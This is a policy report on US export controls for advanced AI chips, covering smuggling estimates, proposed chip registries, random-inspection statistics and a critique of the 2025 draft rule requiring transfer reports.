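# Reporting the Transfer, Resale and Disposal of AI Chips

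## How AI chips change hands and what the law records

AI chip transfer reporting is a proposed addition to US export controls that would require anyone who sells, moves or scraps an advanced AI chip to notify a public authority. An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under those controls, such as Nvidia's H100 or its newer Blackwell chips. Each notice, or transfer report, would update a chip registry, a database of every chip's identity, owner and location. The last holder in the registry, the owner of record, would be responsible if a chip went missing. The goal is an unbroken chain of custody, a record of who has held each chip from factory to disposal. No authority keeps such a record today. The US government only has paperwork from the moment of export, and chips often change hands again after that.

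### From designer to data centre

Nvidia holds an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, according to a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (Grunewald and Fist 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*). Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build them into servers, typically eight to a machine. These companies include Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Some data-centre operators buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder. Others buy from resellers, who get their stock from distributors. There are only a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but there are many small resellers around the world.

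On a large order, the buyer, the server builder and Nvidia often negotiate together, so Nvidia at least knows who claims to be buying. On a small order that passes through a distributor and a couple of resellers, Nvidia may know only the distributor. Even a seller who has met the customer knows little about what happens after delivery. Grunewald and Fist retell a case that the news site The Information uncovered, in which a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre there so that the chips would be in place if Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The chips left for China some weeks later, so an inspector who came before then would have found them where the buyer said they were.

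Some researchers want to supplement such visits with location verification, which checks where a chip is, for instance by timing how long it takes to answer a trusted server. The check relies on attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

### What the export rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It brought advanced AI chips under control in October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and tightened the rules a year later. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS's policy has mostly been to refuse licences for the best chips to China, although in January 2026 it began to consider some earlier-generation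 chips case by case, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's overview, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that the rules forbid.

As well as exports from the United States, the EAR cover re-exports, in which a controlled item goes from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which it passes to a new user or use within the same foreign country. Otherwise the rules would be easy to evade, since a buyer in Malaysia could take delivery lawfully and send the chips on to Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster, a European company paid $1.5 million in January 2026 to settle a case over an in-country transfer by its Chinese subsidiary, which had passed chipmaking items to a factory in China that was on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

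### Who answers for a resale

A foreign reseller who diverts chips is liable under US law because, as US agencies put it, "the law follows the goods". Enforcing that liability is harder. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign firm, but a criminal case needs a Justice Department indictment and, usually, an extradition. Neither is likely to achieve much against a shell company registered online for a few thousand dollars.

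Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Knowledge does not require certainty. Under BIS guidance, warning signs in a transaction ("red flags") oblige a company to ask questions, and it may not protect itself by avoiding the answers. A 2025 criminal complaint against two Chinese nationals, who allegedly exported chips through their California company, ALX Solutions, illustrates such signs: customers with no history of using such hardware, freight forwarders listed as the final buyers, and payments from firms not named on the shipping papers.

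The penalties also depend on state of mind. Breaking the rules is a crime only if the exporter does so wilfully. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company knew of a violation, but Grunewald and Fist say it is reportedly reluctant to do so. They conclude that the law gives companies a reason to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, once they have done the minimum checks. Nvidia, however, has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". It has a point, since widespread smuggling could lead BIS to close whole markets to it. Some chip companies also do more than the law requires, for instance by forbidding resale in their contracts or auditing their distributors' sales data. But most diversion probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips, when a manufacturer's checks are weakest.

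### The records that exist

Several kinds of document record where a chip goes. Where the EAR require a licence, the application names the end user and the quantity. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must also file the shipment's details through the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see these filings, but the public cannot. Companies also have their own papers, such as invoices, purchase orders, end-use statements and bills of lading. BIS has the power to review them, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so, and they point out that documents can be forged.

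All of these describe shipments. Added together, they show how many chips a customer has received over the years, but not how many it has now. Suppose a distributor sends 800 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller sells 500 to a data centre in Malaysia and 300 to a little-known trading company. Both sales leave invoices in private files, but BIS receives no notice of either sale unless that sale needs a licence. A year later, the government's records still show 800 chips going to Singapore and nothing after that. BIS could not count on finding the answer in the reseller's stock records either, because the EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

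One exception is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2024 to let pre-approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips more quickly. In return, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024), the data centres must send BIS a record of their current inventory every six months, including when the items arrived and who received them. Companies that re-export to these data centres must also report every six months, giving the customer's name and address, any intermediaries, the destination, and the quantity, value and export classification of the goods. BIS also requires applicants to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The programme's terms were still in the regulations in June 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

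BIS already has a working model of inventory reporting, including the form of the report and the right to check it. The model covers only operators who apply for the status and pass the vetting, and smugglers have no reason to apply. There is no current list of which chips everyone else holds. The registry proposals of 2023 and the draft reporting rule of 2025 were meant to fill that gap.

### How many chips go missing

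Without such a list, researchers can only estimate how many chips are missing. The most recent full estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, and a Blackwell chip counts as more than one, so the median number of chips is lower, at 466,000. If the median is right, smuggled hardware made up about a third of China's AI computing power.

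Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the figure in two ways. The first method began with the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted these for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling matters most, because the true total is ten times the detected amount if a tenth of smuggling is detected, but only a quarter larger if four fifths is. Epoch's central guess is that a quarter is detected, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, though it concedes that the evidence cannot settle the true share. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second a median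 of 700,000.

Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, also account for nearly nine tenths of the chips in the listed cases. The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg's report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves 50,000 unexplained, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. With a registry, BIS could make the same comparison for any large buyer without relying on press reports.

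The first estimate policymakers knew was Grunewald and Fist's, from June 2025, which put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and measures the spread of the results. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts place large orders with the manufacturers and send part of the delivery on to China. For the shell-company route, they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. They based the number of sellers mainly on a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 distributors, of whom the reporters had verified 25.

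As a check, the two authors searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for whole servers and 75 for single cards. The stock figures that sellers gave averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips, close to the paper's figure of 100,000. But only some sellers on one of the three sites gave stock figures, and the authors warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest deals would never appear on a public website. They take the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

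An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk has since extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none |
| ChinaTalk | starts from the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

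The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources and assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch took its 2024 range for the number of sellers, and most of its assumptions about their sales, from the CNAS model. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Customs data offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it.

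Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers that the diversion of AI chips is "a fact", and the evidence supports him. At least one defendant has pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, a US case over at least $160 million worth of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reported both remarks. The scale of diversion remains uncertain by a factor of five or more.

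### The agency that would read the reports

BIS is small for the work it already has. Its headcount has fallen by 101 people, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story that Transport Topics ran in April 2026. Those figures imply that about 430 people were left. Licensing has also slowed, from an average of 38 days per application in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that a long government shutdown and a fall in applications explained part of the drop in licences processed.

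Funding for enforcement is growing from a low base. Grunewald and Fist put the enforcement budget at $55 million in 2024. According to Kessler's testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas. He said his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked for $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal 2027, nearly double the 2026 level of about $235 million. Enforcement would get $301 million of the requested amount, enough for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

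Congress has not yet decided. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* shows the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* shows $414.2 million in that committee's bill, which came out in November 2026. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators still had no deal in early December.

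## Proposals for a chip registry, 2023 to 2025

The first detailed proposal for a chip registry was part of a plan to monitor AI training, in which smuggling was a side issue. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how governments could check that nobody was training a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Under the plan, chips would log traces of their work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The inspectors would need to know which chips exist and who owns them, because a company could otherwise train a forbidden model on undeclared chips. Shavit therefore proposed a "chip owner directory", which would need updating after every resale or report of damage.

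Seven months later, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied the idea to export controls in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). It followed a longer report, Grunewald and Aird's *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023). Fist and Grunewald argued that BIS could not enforce its rules properly because it had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. They suggested collecting the data through a licence with a "presumption of approval", which BIS would normally grant on condition that the exporter filed reports. BIS already required similar reports after shipments of certain high-performance computers. Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China in 2023, and they wanted a registry in place before the trade grew.

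### How a registry would work

Registration starts at the factory, where each chip needs an identity that its owner cannot easily change or copy. Many chips already have a serial number burned into them, which an inspector can read from the chip or through software. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest adding a physical identifier during production, though they call it an open question how to do this cheaply without harming the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a device by tiny irregularities unique to its circuits.

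The manufacturer then enters the chip in the registry under its first owner. Production is the easiest stage to watch because, by Shavit's count, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. A factory might still leave some of its chips unrecorded. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and consider them unlikely because advanced chips are so hard to make. Inspectors could look for them by putting instruments on the production machines or checking how much raw material a factory buys.

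After that, anyone who sells a chip files a transfer report. The proposals differ on what else owners must report. The CNAS version covers chips that an owner has resold, destroyed or lost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would require sellers to apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they gave notice of every resale or relocation. If owners had to report only sales, a cloud company could divert chips by shipping its own servers from Malaysia to China, and the registry would not show the move.

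An audit then compares the registry with the chips a firm actually holds. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 chips and later reports that it has resold 600 and scrapped 20. It should still hold 380, but an auditor counts 300, which leaves 80 unaccounted for. If the registry lists each chip separately, the auditor can also identify the missing 80, and if one of them turns up in Shenzhen, its number links it to the firm. A registry of totals would show the same gap but would not provide that link. It would also let the firm hide the gap by borrowing 80 chips from another firm on the day of the count.

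This comparison exposes a firm that sells chips without reporting the sale, but a firm can defeat it with a false report. If the firm had reported 680 chips as resold, with 80 of them going to a shell company, the count would have matched the registry. The auditor would have to trace the 80 chips to the shell company and count them there.

### Who answers for a missing chip

Most of the proposals hold someone responsible for the chips at every stage. Shavit applied this principle to unfinished chips on their way from the factory to the packaging plant, making the most recent holder responsible for any that went missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) extends it to finished chips. The latest holder in the chain of custody would be responsible for a diverted chip, which would give every company in the chain a reason to look out for diversion.

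A registry would be a large change from current practice, in which a seller's liability for later diversion depends on what it knew. The authority would only need to show that the owner of record could not produce the chip, not where the chip had gone or what the owner knew. Honest sellers would also have a reason to report sales promptly, because they would remain the owner of record until they did.

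Liability has little effect on an owner with no assets. The shell company in Malaysia that bought about 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer would have become the owner of record, and it could then have closed. The CNAS proposal partly addresses this problem. A missing chip would lead to an investigation of the owner, any previous owners, or both, and BIS could issue a temporary denial order to stop a suspect company from buying more. Investigators could then ask the reseller why it sold 2,400 chips to a company with no history. A registry would help them by showing every sale the reseller had made and how many of its customers had later lost their chips.

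### Random checks

No agency could count every chip in every data centre. A registry makes this unnecessary because it provides a list from which to draw a random sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the registered chips is missing. Each check then has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The probability that *n* checks in a row all do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

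1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of chips are missing, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The table gives the approximate number of checks needed for other shares.

| Share of registered chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 60 |
| 1% | 230 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 3,000 |

Fist and Grunewald used the same formula. They wanted to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, roughly enough for a large AI training cluster, from a stock they put at 1 million exported chips. That loss is 1 percent of the stock, so 229 checks give 90 percent confidence of detecting it. To have that confidence within any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year. If the stock grew to 10 million, 10,000 chips would be 0.1 percent of it, and BIS would need about ten times as many checks.

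The CNAS paper estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million. A full programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million annually, or about 5 percent of BIS's 2023 budget. Shavit's plan would need far more inspections, about 232,000 a year for a world stock of 10 million chips, and about as many inspectors as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs. It would need more because Shavit wanted to catch a single illegal training run within 30 days of its end, and on the paper's figures such a run might use only about 1,300 chips for a month. Stolen or smuggled stock is easier to find because there is more of it and more time to look.

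Smugglers have also moved far more chips than the 10,000 that Fist and Grunewald wanted to detect. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate had been on a register of 10 million, a little over 60 random checks would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

However, the formula assumes that inspectors always recognise when a chip they check is missing. An owner might present a different chip with a forged identity, or persuade the inspector that the chip was away for repair. If inspectors recognised only half of the missing chips they checked, 300 checks would give a 78 percent chance of finding one where 1 percent were missing, instead of 95 percent. The formula also assumes that the missing chips are on the register, because a random draw can select only listed chips. Every chip sold before the registry began would be unlisted until its owner declared it. Shavit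 warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold.

One missing chip is also weak evidence of how many others are gone. It mainly helps the authority choose which owner to audit in full. Fist and Grunewald suggest that BIS check trusted cloud companies less often and riskier buyers more often. BIS could check a chip by visiting the data centre or by requiring the owner to send the chip in at short notice.

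Some researchers would rather have the chips enforce the rules themselves. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes an operating licence, in which a security module stops the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a digital key. A registry would still be needed, because a regulator cannot sensibly decide whether to renew a chip's key without knowing who owns the chip. The report concludes that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track the ownership of data-centre chips and, where required, inspections for tampering. Similarly, verifying a chip's location reveals diversion only if there is a record of where the chip is allowed to be. The report also estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, whereas a registry could start with the serial numbers that chips already have.

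### Chips reported as scrapped

Disposal is the easiest part of the record to falsify. The authority can ask a buyer whether chips reported as sold arrived, but there may be nobody else to ask about a chip reported as scrapped. Reporting a chip as scrapped also removes it from the stock the firm must account for and from the list that inspectors sample. In the earlier example, the firm with 80 missing chips could have reported 100 scrapped instead of 20, and the audit would have found nothing wrong.

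Because some chips do fail, an operator could sell working chips and report them as failed. The CNAS paper estimated that about 5 percent of advanced AI chips fail each year in heavy use. Lacking public data on such chips, it started with the annual failure rate of 0.92 percent implied by Nvidia's specification for the A100, an older AI chip. It multiplied that rate by about five, because an earlier chip had failed about five times as often in a supercomputer as its specification implied. The estimate was meant to show that inspections would disrupt data centres much less than ordinary breakdowns do. It could also be used to check claims that chips were scrapped, but only loosely. An operator with 10,000 chips and a true failure rate of 1 percent would lose 100 a year, but could report 500 without exceeding the estimate and sell the other 400.

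Shavit proposed investigating when one owner reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. That would cover a suspicious warehouse fire but not false reports of failure made a few at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call for verified decommissioning of any chip its owner declares inoperable or obsolete, so that supposedly dead chips "do not get quietly resold". They compare this to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. Including obsolete chips is sensible, because a data centre may retire thousands of working chips at once when it upgrades, and some of these will still be worth smuggling.

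The paper does not set out a procedure and lists the task among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no clean technical solution. At a minimum, someone other than the owner would have to match the serial number to the chip and see it destroyed. That would be practical for a large batch at a single site, but harder for chips that fail one at a time across hundreds of data centres, unless owners stored their dead chips until an inspector came or sent them to an approved recycler.

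### International versions

Fist and Grunewald wanted BIS to run the registry. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* also considered a US requirement, and Grunewald and Fist drafted one in June 2025. Other authors wanted an international registry, usually because they had aims beyond export control. Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met international standards for AI safety. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, wanted governments to be able to halt the training of dangerously powerful models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance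 with a treaty.

These aims affect who would keep the records. In Belfield's plan, the United States and its allies would set up the registry, using reports from chip producers, sellers and resellers. It could start with as few as six companies: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This smaller registry would be quick to arrange and cover much of the world's stock, but it would do little against smuggling because it would leave out distributors and resellers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would create a new international body to run a central database of each chip's owner, location and declared use. They accept that this body might have no power over sovereign states. It would set standards and flag suspicious cases, and national customs agencies would seize unregistered chips.

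The plans also rely on different inspectors. Belfield suggests random audits and visits along the whole supply chain, from factories to data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use certified outside auditors, surprise inspections and software that flags odd patterns, such as a chip reporting from the wrong region. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government may itself be cheating, so they want international inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and then install security cameras to make sure that none leave. With only a single count, chips could be removed after the inspectors had gone, as in the Malaysian case.

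Belfield would register only state-of-the-art data-centre chips, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would register every AI chip above a set level of computing power. Scher and Thiergart warn against leaving out small sites. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a state that wanted to cheat could combine many data centres with, say, 5,000 chips each.

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, which would make an incomplete registry less of a problem. Scher and Thiergart disagree, because they think covert sites may be hard to detect and that following the chips is more reliable. Their view seems safer. Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centres contain ordinary computing hardware, so a satellite picture of a large building with heavy cooling equipment may not show whether there are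 AI chips inside.

None of the international plans is close to adoption. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that countries left outside the agreement could resent it as unfair. A US registry would not need a treaty, but it would depend on foreign companies reporting truthfully to an American agency.

### Privacy and small buyers

A registry would give governments new information about who owns computing power. Sastry and colleagues, who describe the idea without endorsing it, ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse that information. They also worry about leaks. Cloud companies publish little about the location and capacity of their data centres, and a single database of both would be an obvious target for foreign spies and commercial rivals.

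Their reply to the privacy objection is that governments already track many transactions, including cash payments of more than $10,000 to American businesses, and that a registry could be limited to certain chips or to large volumes. It would then affect very few private individuals. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A registry of owners and locations would also record much less than some other forms of monitoring, since it would not show what anyone was computing.

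Limiting the registry in this way protects individuals but not cloud companies, because the registry would still record the companies' holdings. Their protection has to come from how the agency handles the data. Sastry and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, restricting access and using secure channels. How well these measures would work depends on the agency's security.

Exempting small buyers also has a drawback. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy data-centre chips, as long as they account for only a small fraction of sales. The CNAS paper suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, about one server, on a similar condition. A smuggler could collect 10,000 chips through 1,250 such purchases. To prevent this, the exemption would have to depend on how many chips a buyer had acquired in total, and sellers would have to report even small sales so that the total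 could be tracked.

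## The 2025 draft rule for reporting transfers

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist drafted a reporting rule that BIS could add to the EAR. It is simpler than their 2023 plan because it leaves out random inspections. Owners would report transfers of AI chips to BIS, which would keep the reports in a database and use them to direct its investigations. Grunewald and Fist say BIS could do this with its current powers and budget. Mitt Romney, then a US senator, had mentioned a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024.

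### What owners would report

The duty applies when more than 100 items under control code 4A090 change owner or location within any three-month period, and the change involves a foreign company or place. It would cover a sale from Dell to a data centre in Malaysia and a later sale by that data centre to another Malaysian firm, but not a sale from Dell to an American company's data centre in Texas.

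The owner before the transfer, normally the seller, must make sure that BIS gets the report. It consists of the purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with these details for each item:

- the serial number, meaning the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device
- the product name and export control code
- the item's status, meaning whether the owner has declared it lost
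- the new owner's name, address and telephone number
- the same details for whoever owns or runs the place where the item is going
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end

The spreadsheet has no column for the old owner or the old address. A purchase order would normally identify the seller, but a company that moves its own servers has no purchase order. The omission matters most in a chip's first report, because the database has no earlier entry to compare it with. BIS could fix this by adding a column for each.

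The draft defines an "ownership change" as any transfer of ownership from one entity to another, even if the chips stay where they are. This includes gifts and transfers between affiliated companies, and a merger may count if it gives a new entity control. A "location change" is any movement from one physical address to another, even when a company moves chips between its own buildings. A temporary move for a demonstration also counts unless BIS exempts it.

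Reports are due by the last day of the month after the transfer, so BIS might not learn of a 1 March sale until 30 April. In the Malaysian shell-company case, an on-time report of the chips' arrival could have reached BIS after the chips had left for China. The deadline can also pass before a reseller reaches the reporting threshold, which is measured over three months. A reseller that sells 60 items in January and 50 in March crosses the threshold in March, but its report on the January sale was due at the end of February.

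### The thermal-camera precedent

The draft is modelled on a rule for thermal imaging cameras in Part 743 of the EAR, which covers special reports. Since May 2009, American exporters have had to report certain shipments of more than 100 cameras that go abroad without an individual licence. Twice a year they email BIS the customer's details, the model numbers and quantities, and the serial number of each camera that has one. Grunewald and Fist kept the threshold of 100 and much of the wording. Their deadline is the same as Part 743's deadline for reports on high-performance computers.

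The camera rule applies only to exports. If a foreign distributor sells the cameras to another foreign company, the rule does not require either company to report the sale. The rule shows that BIS can collect serial numbers from exporters by email, but it is not a precedent for tracking resales abroad.

Some of the borrowed wording could also exclude resales abroad. The draft's paragraph on data fields refers to "each export", and its start date applies to "exports made on or after" a given day. In the EAR, an export is a shipment out of the United States, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur could argue that it need not report a sale to a neighbour. The paper makes clear that the rule is meant to cover re-exports and changes of ownership, and BIS could easily correct the wording. The rule would also need a new section number, because the draft uses § 743.7, which is already assigned to a report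 on transistor technology.

### Who would fall below the threshold

The draft does not define "item", and its control code, 4A090, only partly clarifies the term. The EAR list bare chips under a separate code, 3A090, while 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain those chips. One item could therefore be a card with one H100 or a server with eight. Read literally, the draft would not cover unmounted chips.

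The reporting duty would begin at 101 chips if BIS counted each card as one item, but at 808 if it counted each eight-chip server as one. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. If BIS counted each rack as one item, an owner could transfer 7,200 chips in three months without a report.

The paper's figures show which sellers this affects. Grunewald and Fist calculate from press reports that an average seller of smuggled chips sells about 200 a year, or 50 a quarter. They also cite typical monthly orders in the hundreds and single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The table uses 200 chips a month as an example of the middle group.

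| Chips transferred in three months | Counting single-chip cards | Counting eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (average seller) | 50 items, no report | about 6 items, no report |
| 600 (200 a month) | 600 items, report | 75 items, no report |
| 2,000 (single deal) | 2,000 items, report | 250 items, report |
| 2,400 (single deal) | 2,400 items, report | 300 items, report |
| 4,800 (single deal) | 4,800 items, report | 600 items, report |

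The largest deals must be reported whether BIS counts cards or servers, and the average seller is exempt either way. The choice matters for the regular traders in between. If BIS counted cards, the roughly 70 distributors in the Wall Street Journal's count could together move 28,000 chips a year without a report by each staying just within the threshold. If it counted servers, they could move 224,000, which is more than the paper's median estimate for all smuggling to China in 2024.

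More sales must be reported if the threshold applies to a seller's total transfers. A distributor that sold 50 cards to each of four shell companies would have transferred 200 and would have to report all four sales. This is the natural reading, since the seller files the report, but the draft does not state it. Smugglers could still stay below the threshold by buying from many small resellers or by dividing their stock among several of their own companies.

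The simplest fix would be to define an item as one chip, regardless of what it is mounted in. Another would be to count computing power, as BIS has since done in a different rule. That rule took effect in November 2026 and restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restrictions apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power used in the export rules. That is roughly 760 H100s, regardless of how many servers they are in.

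### Transfers the draft would miss

Leases and loans do not count as ownership changes, but some count as location changes. If a Singaporean company leases 200 servers to a firm in Jakarta and ships them there, it must report the move. The report will name whoever runs the data centre in Jakarta, but not necessarily the firm renting the servers. If the servers stay in Singapore, the company need not report the lease, even if the customer is Chinese. Companies also need not report renting out computing power over the internet.

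The draft also does little about lost or scrapped chips. An owner can mark an item as lost in the spreadsheet, but only a change of owner or location triggers a report. A company that discovers 200 servers missing from its warehouse has no clear duty to tell BIS, because it may not know whether anyone has moved them. The spreadsheet has no status for destroyed chips, and destroying a large batch on site would not trigger a report, although sending it to a recycler would count as a change of location. The 2023 plan covered both lost and destroyed chips, and that part would be worth restoring.

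Sales within the United States are another gap. An American distributor would not have had to report selling chips to ALX Solutions, the California company in the 2025 criminal complaint, if it delivered them domestically. ALX would have had to report any large shipment abroad, but if it had failed to do so, BIS would have had no entry showing that ALX ever held the chips.

A dishonest owner's failure to report a transfer is more useful to investigators when the owner is abroad. Suppose a reseller in Singapore reports selling 300 servers to a trading company, which secretly sends them to China. The database still lists the trading company as the owner of record, with its address and all 300 serial numbers. But an honest company that kept its servers would have the same kind of entry, so BIS would notice the diversion only if it checked. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS could ask an owner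 to verify a chip's location electronically. Without that or an inspection, the draft rule would mainly help BIS trace chips already found in China.

### Penalties and cost

Under the draft rule, failing to report would itself violate the EAR, so BIS would not need to prove that the owner had diverted any chips. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. At the paper's price of about $30,000 per H100, an unreported sale of 101 chips would be worth about $3 million, and the penalty could reach about $6 million. BIS could also put the company on the Entity List and advise Nvidia and others to stop supplying it.

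These threats should work on an established distributor, which needs a steady supply of chips and would be foolish to risk it to avoid filing a report. They would hardly deter a shell company. The rule would therefore be most useful if honest sellers reported the shell company's purchases, and whether they do again depends on the threshold.

Grunewald and Fist expect the cost to sellers to be "minor and manageable". Large sellers probably track most of the information already and could automate the reports, while small distributors sell few enough chips to fill in the spreadsheet by hand. This is plausible for sales, though the paper gives no estimate in dollars or hours. Reporting location changes could be more of a burden. Read literally, the definition of a location change covers a stop at a freight forwarder's warehouse, so one delivery might require several reports. An exemption for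 goods in transit would remove most of this work, but smugglers could exploit it unless it had a short time limit.

The claim that BIS needs no extra money is harder to accept. Receiving emails costs little, but someone has to match serial numbers, chase missing reports and visit suspicious buyers. The same paper recommends that Congress increase BIS's budget by 64 percent. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied chip registration in April 2024, doubted that BIS could enforce such a policy without more funding.

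### Reports between foreign companies

Convergence Analysis considered the registration of new chips separately from the reporting of later transfers. It thought registration would be easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips and BIS would need only two or three American companies to comply. The CNAS draft does not require manufacturers to register new chips, so a chip would enter the database only when an owner reported sending it abroad or selling it to a foreign company. If manufacturers registered their chips, BIS would have a list of all new chips, including those whose later owners never reported anything.

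Convergence Analysis found that American organisations already had to report transfers of some goods, such as military technology, but found no precedent for enforcing such a requirement on transfers between two foreign organisations. It concluded that a global requirement would need a "drastic expansion" of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The United States could threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, including by denying them future chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly to this extension of American power and surveillance.

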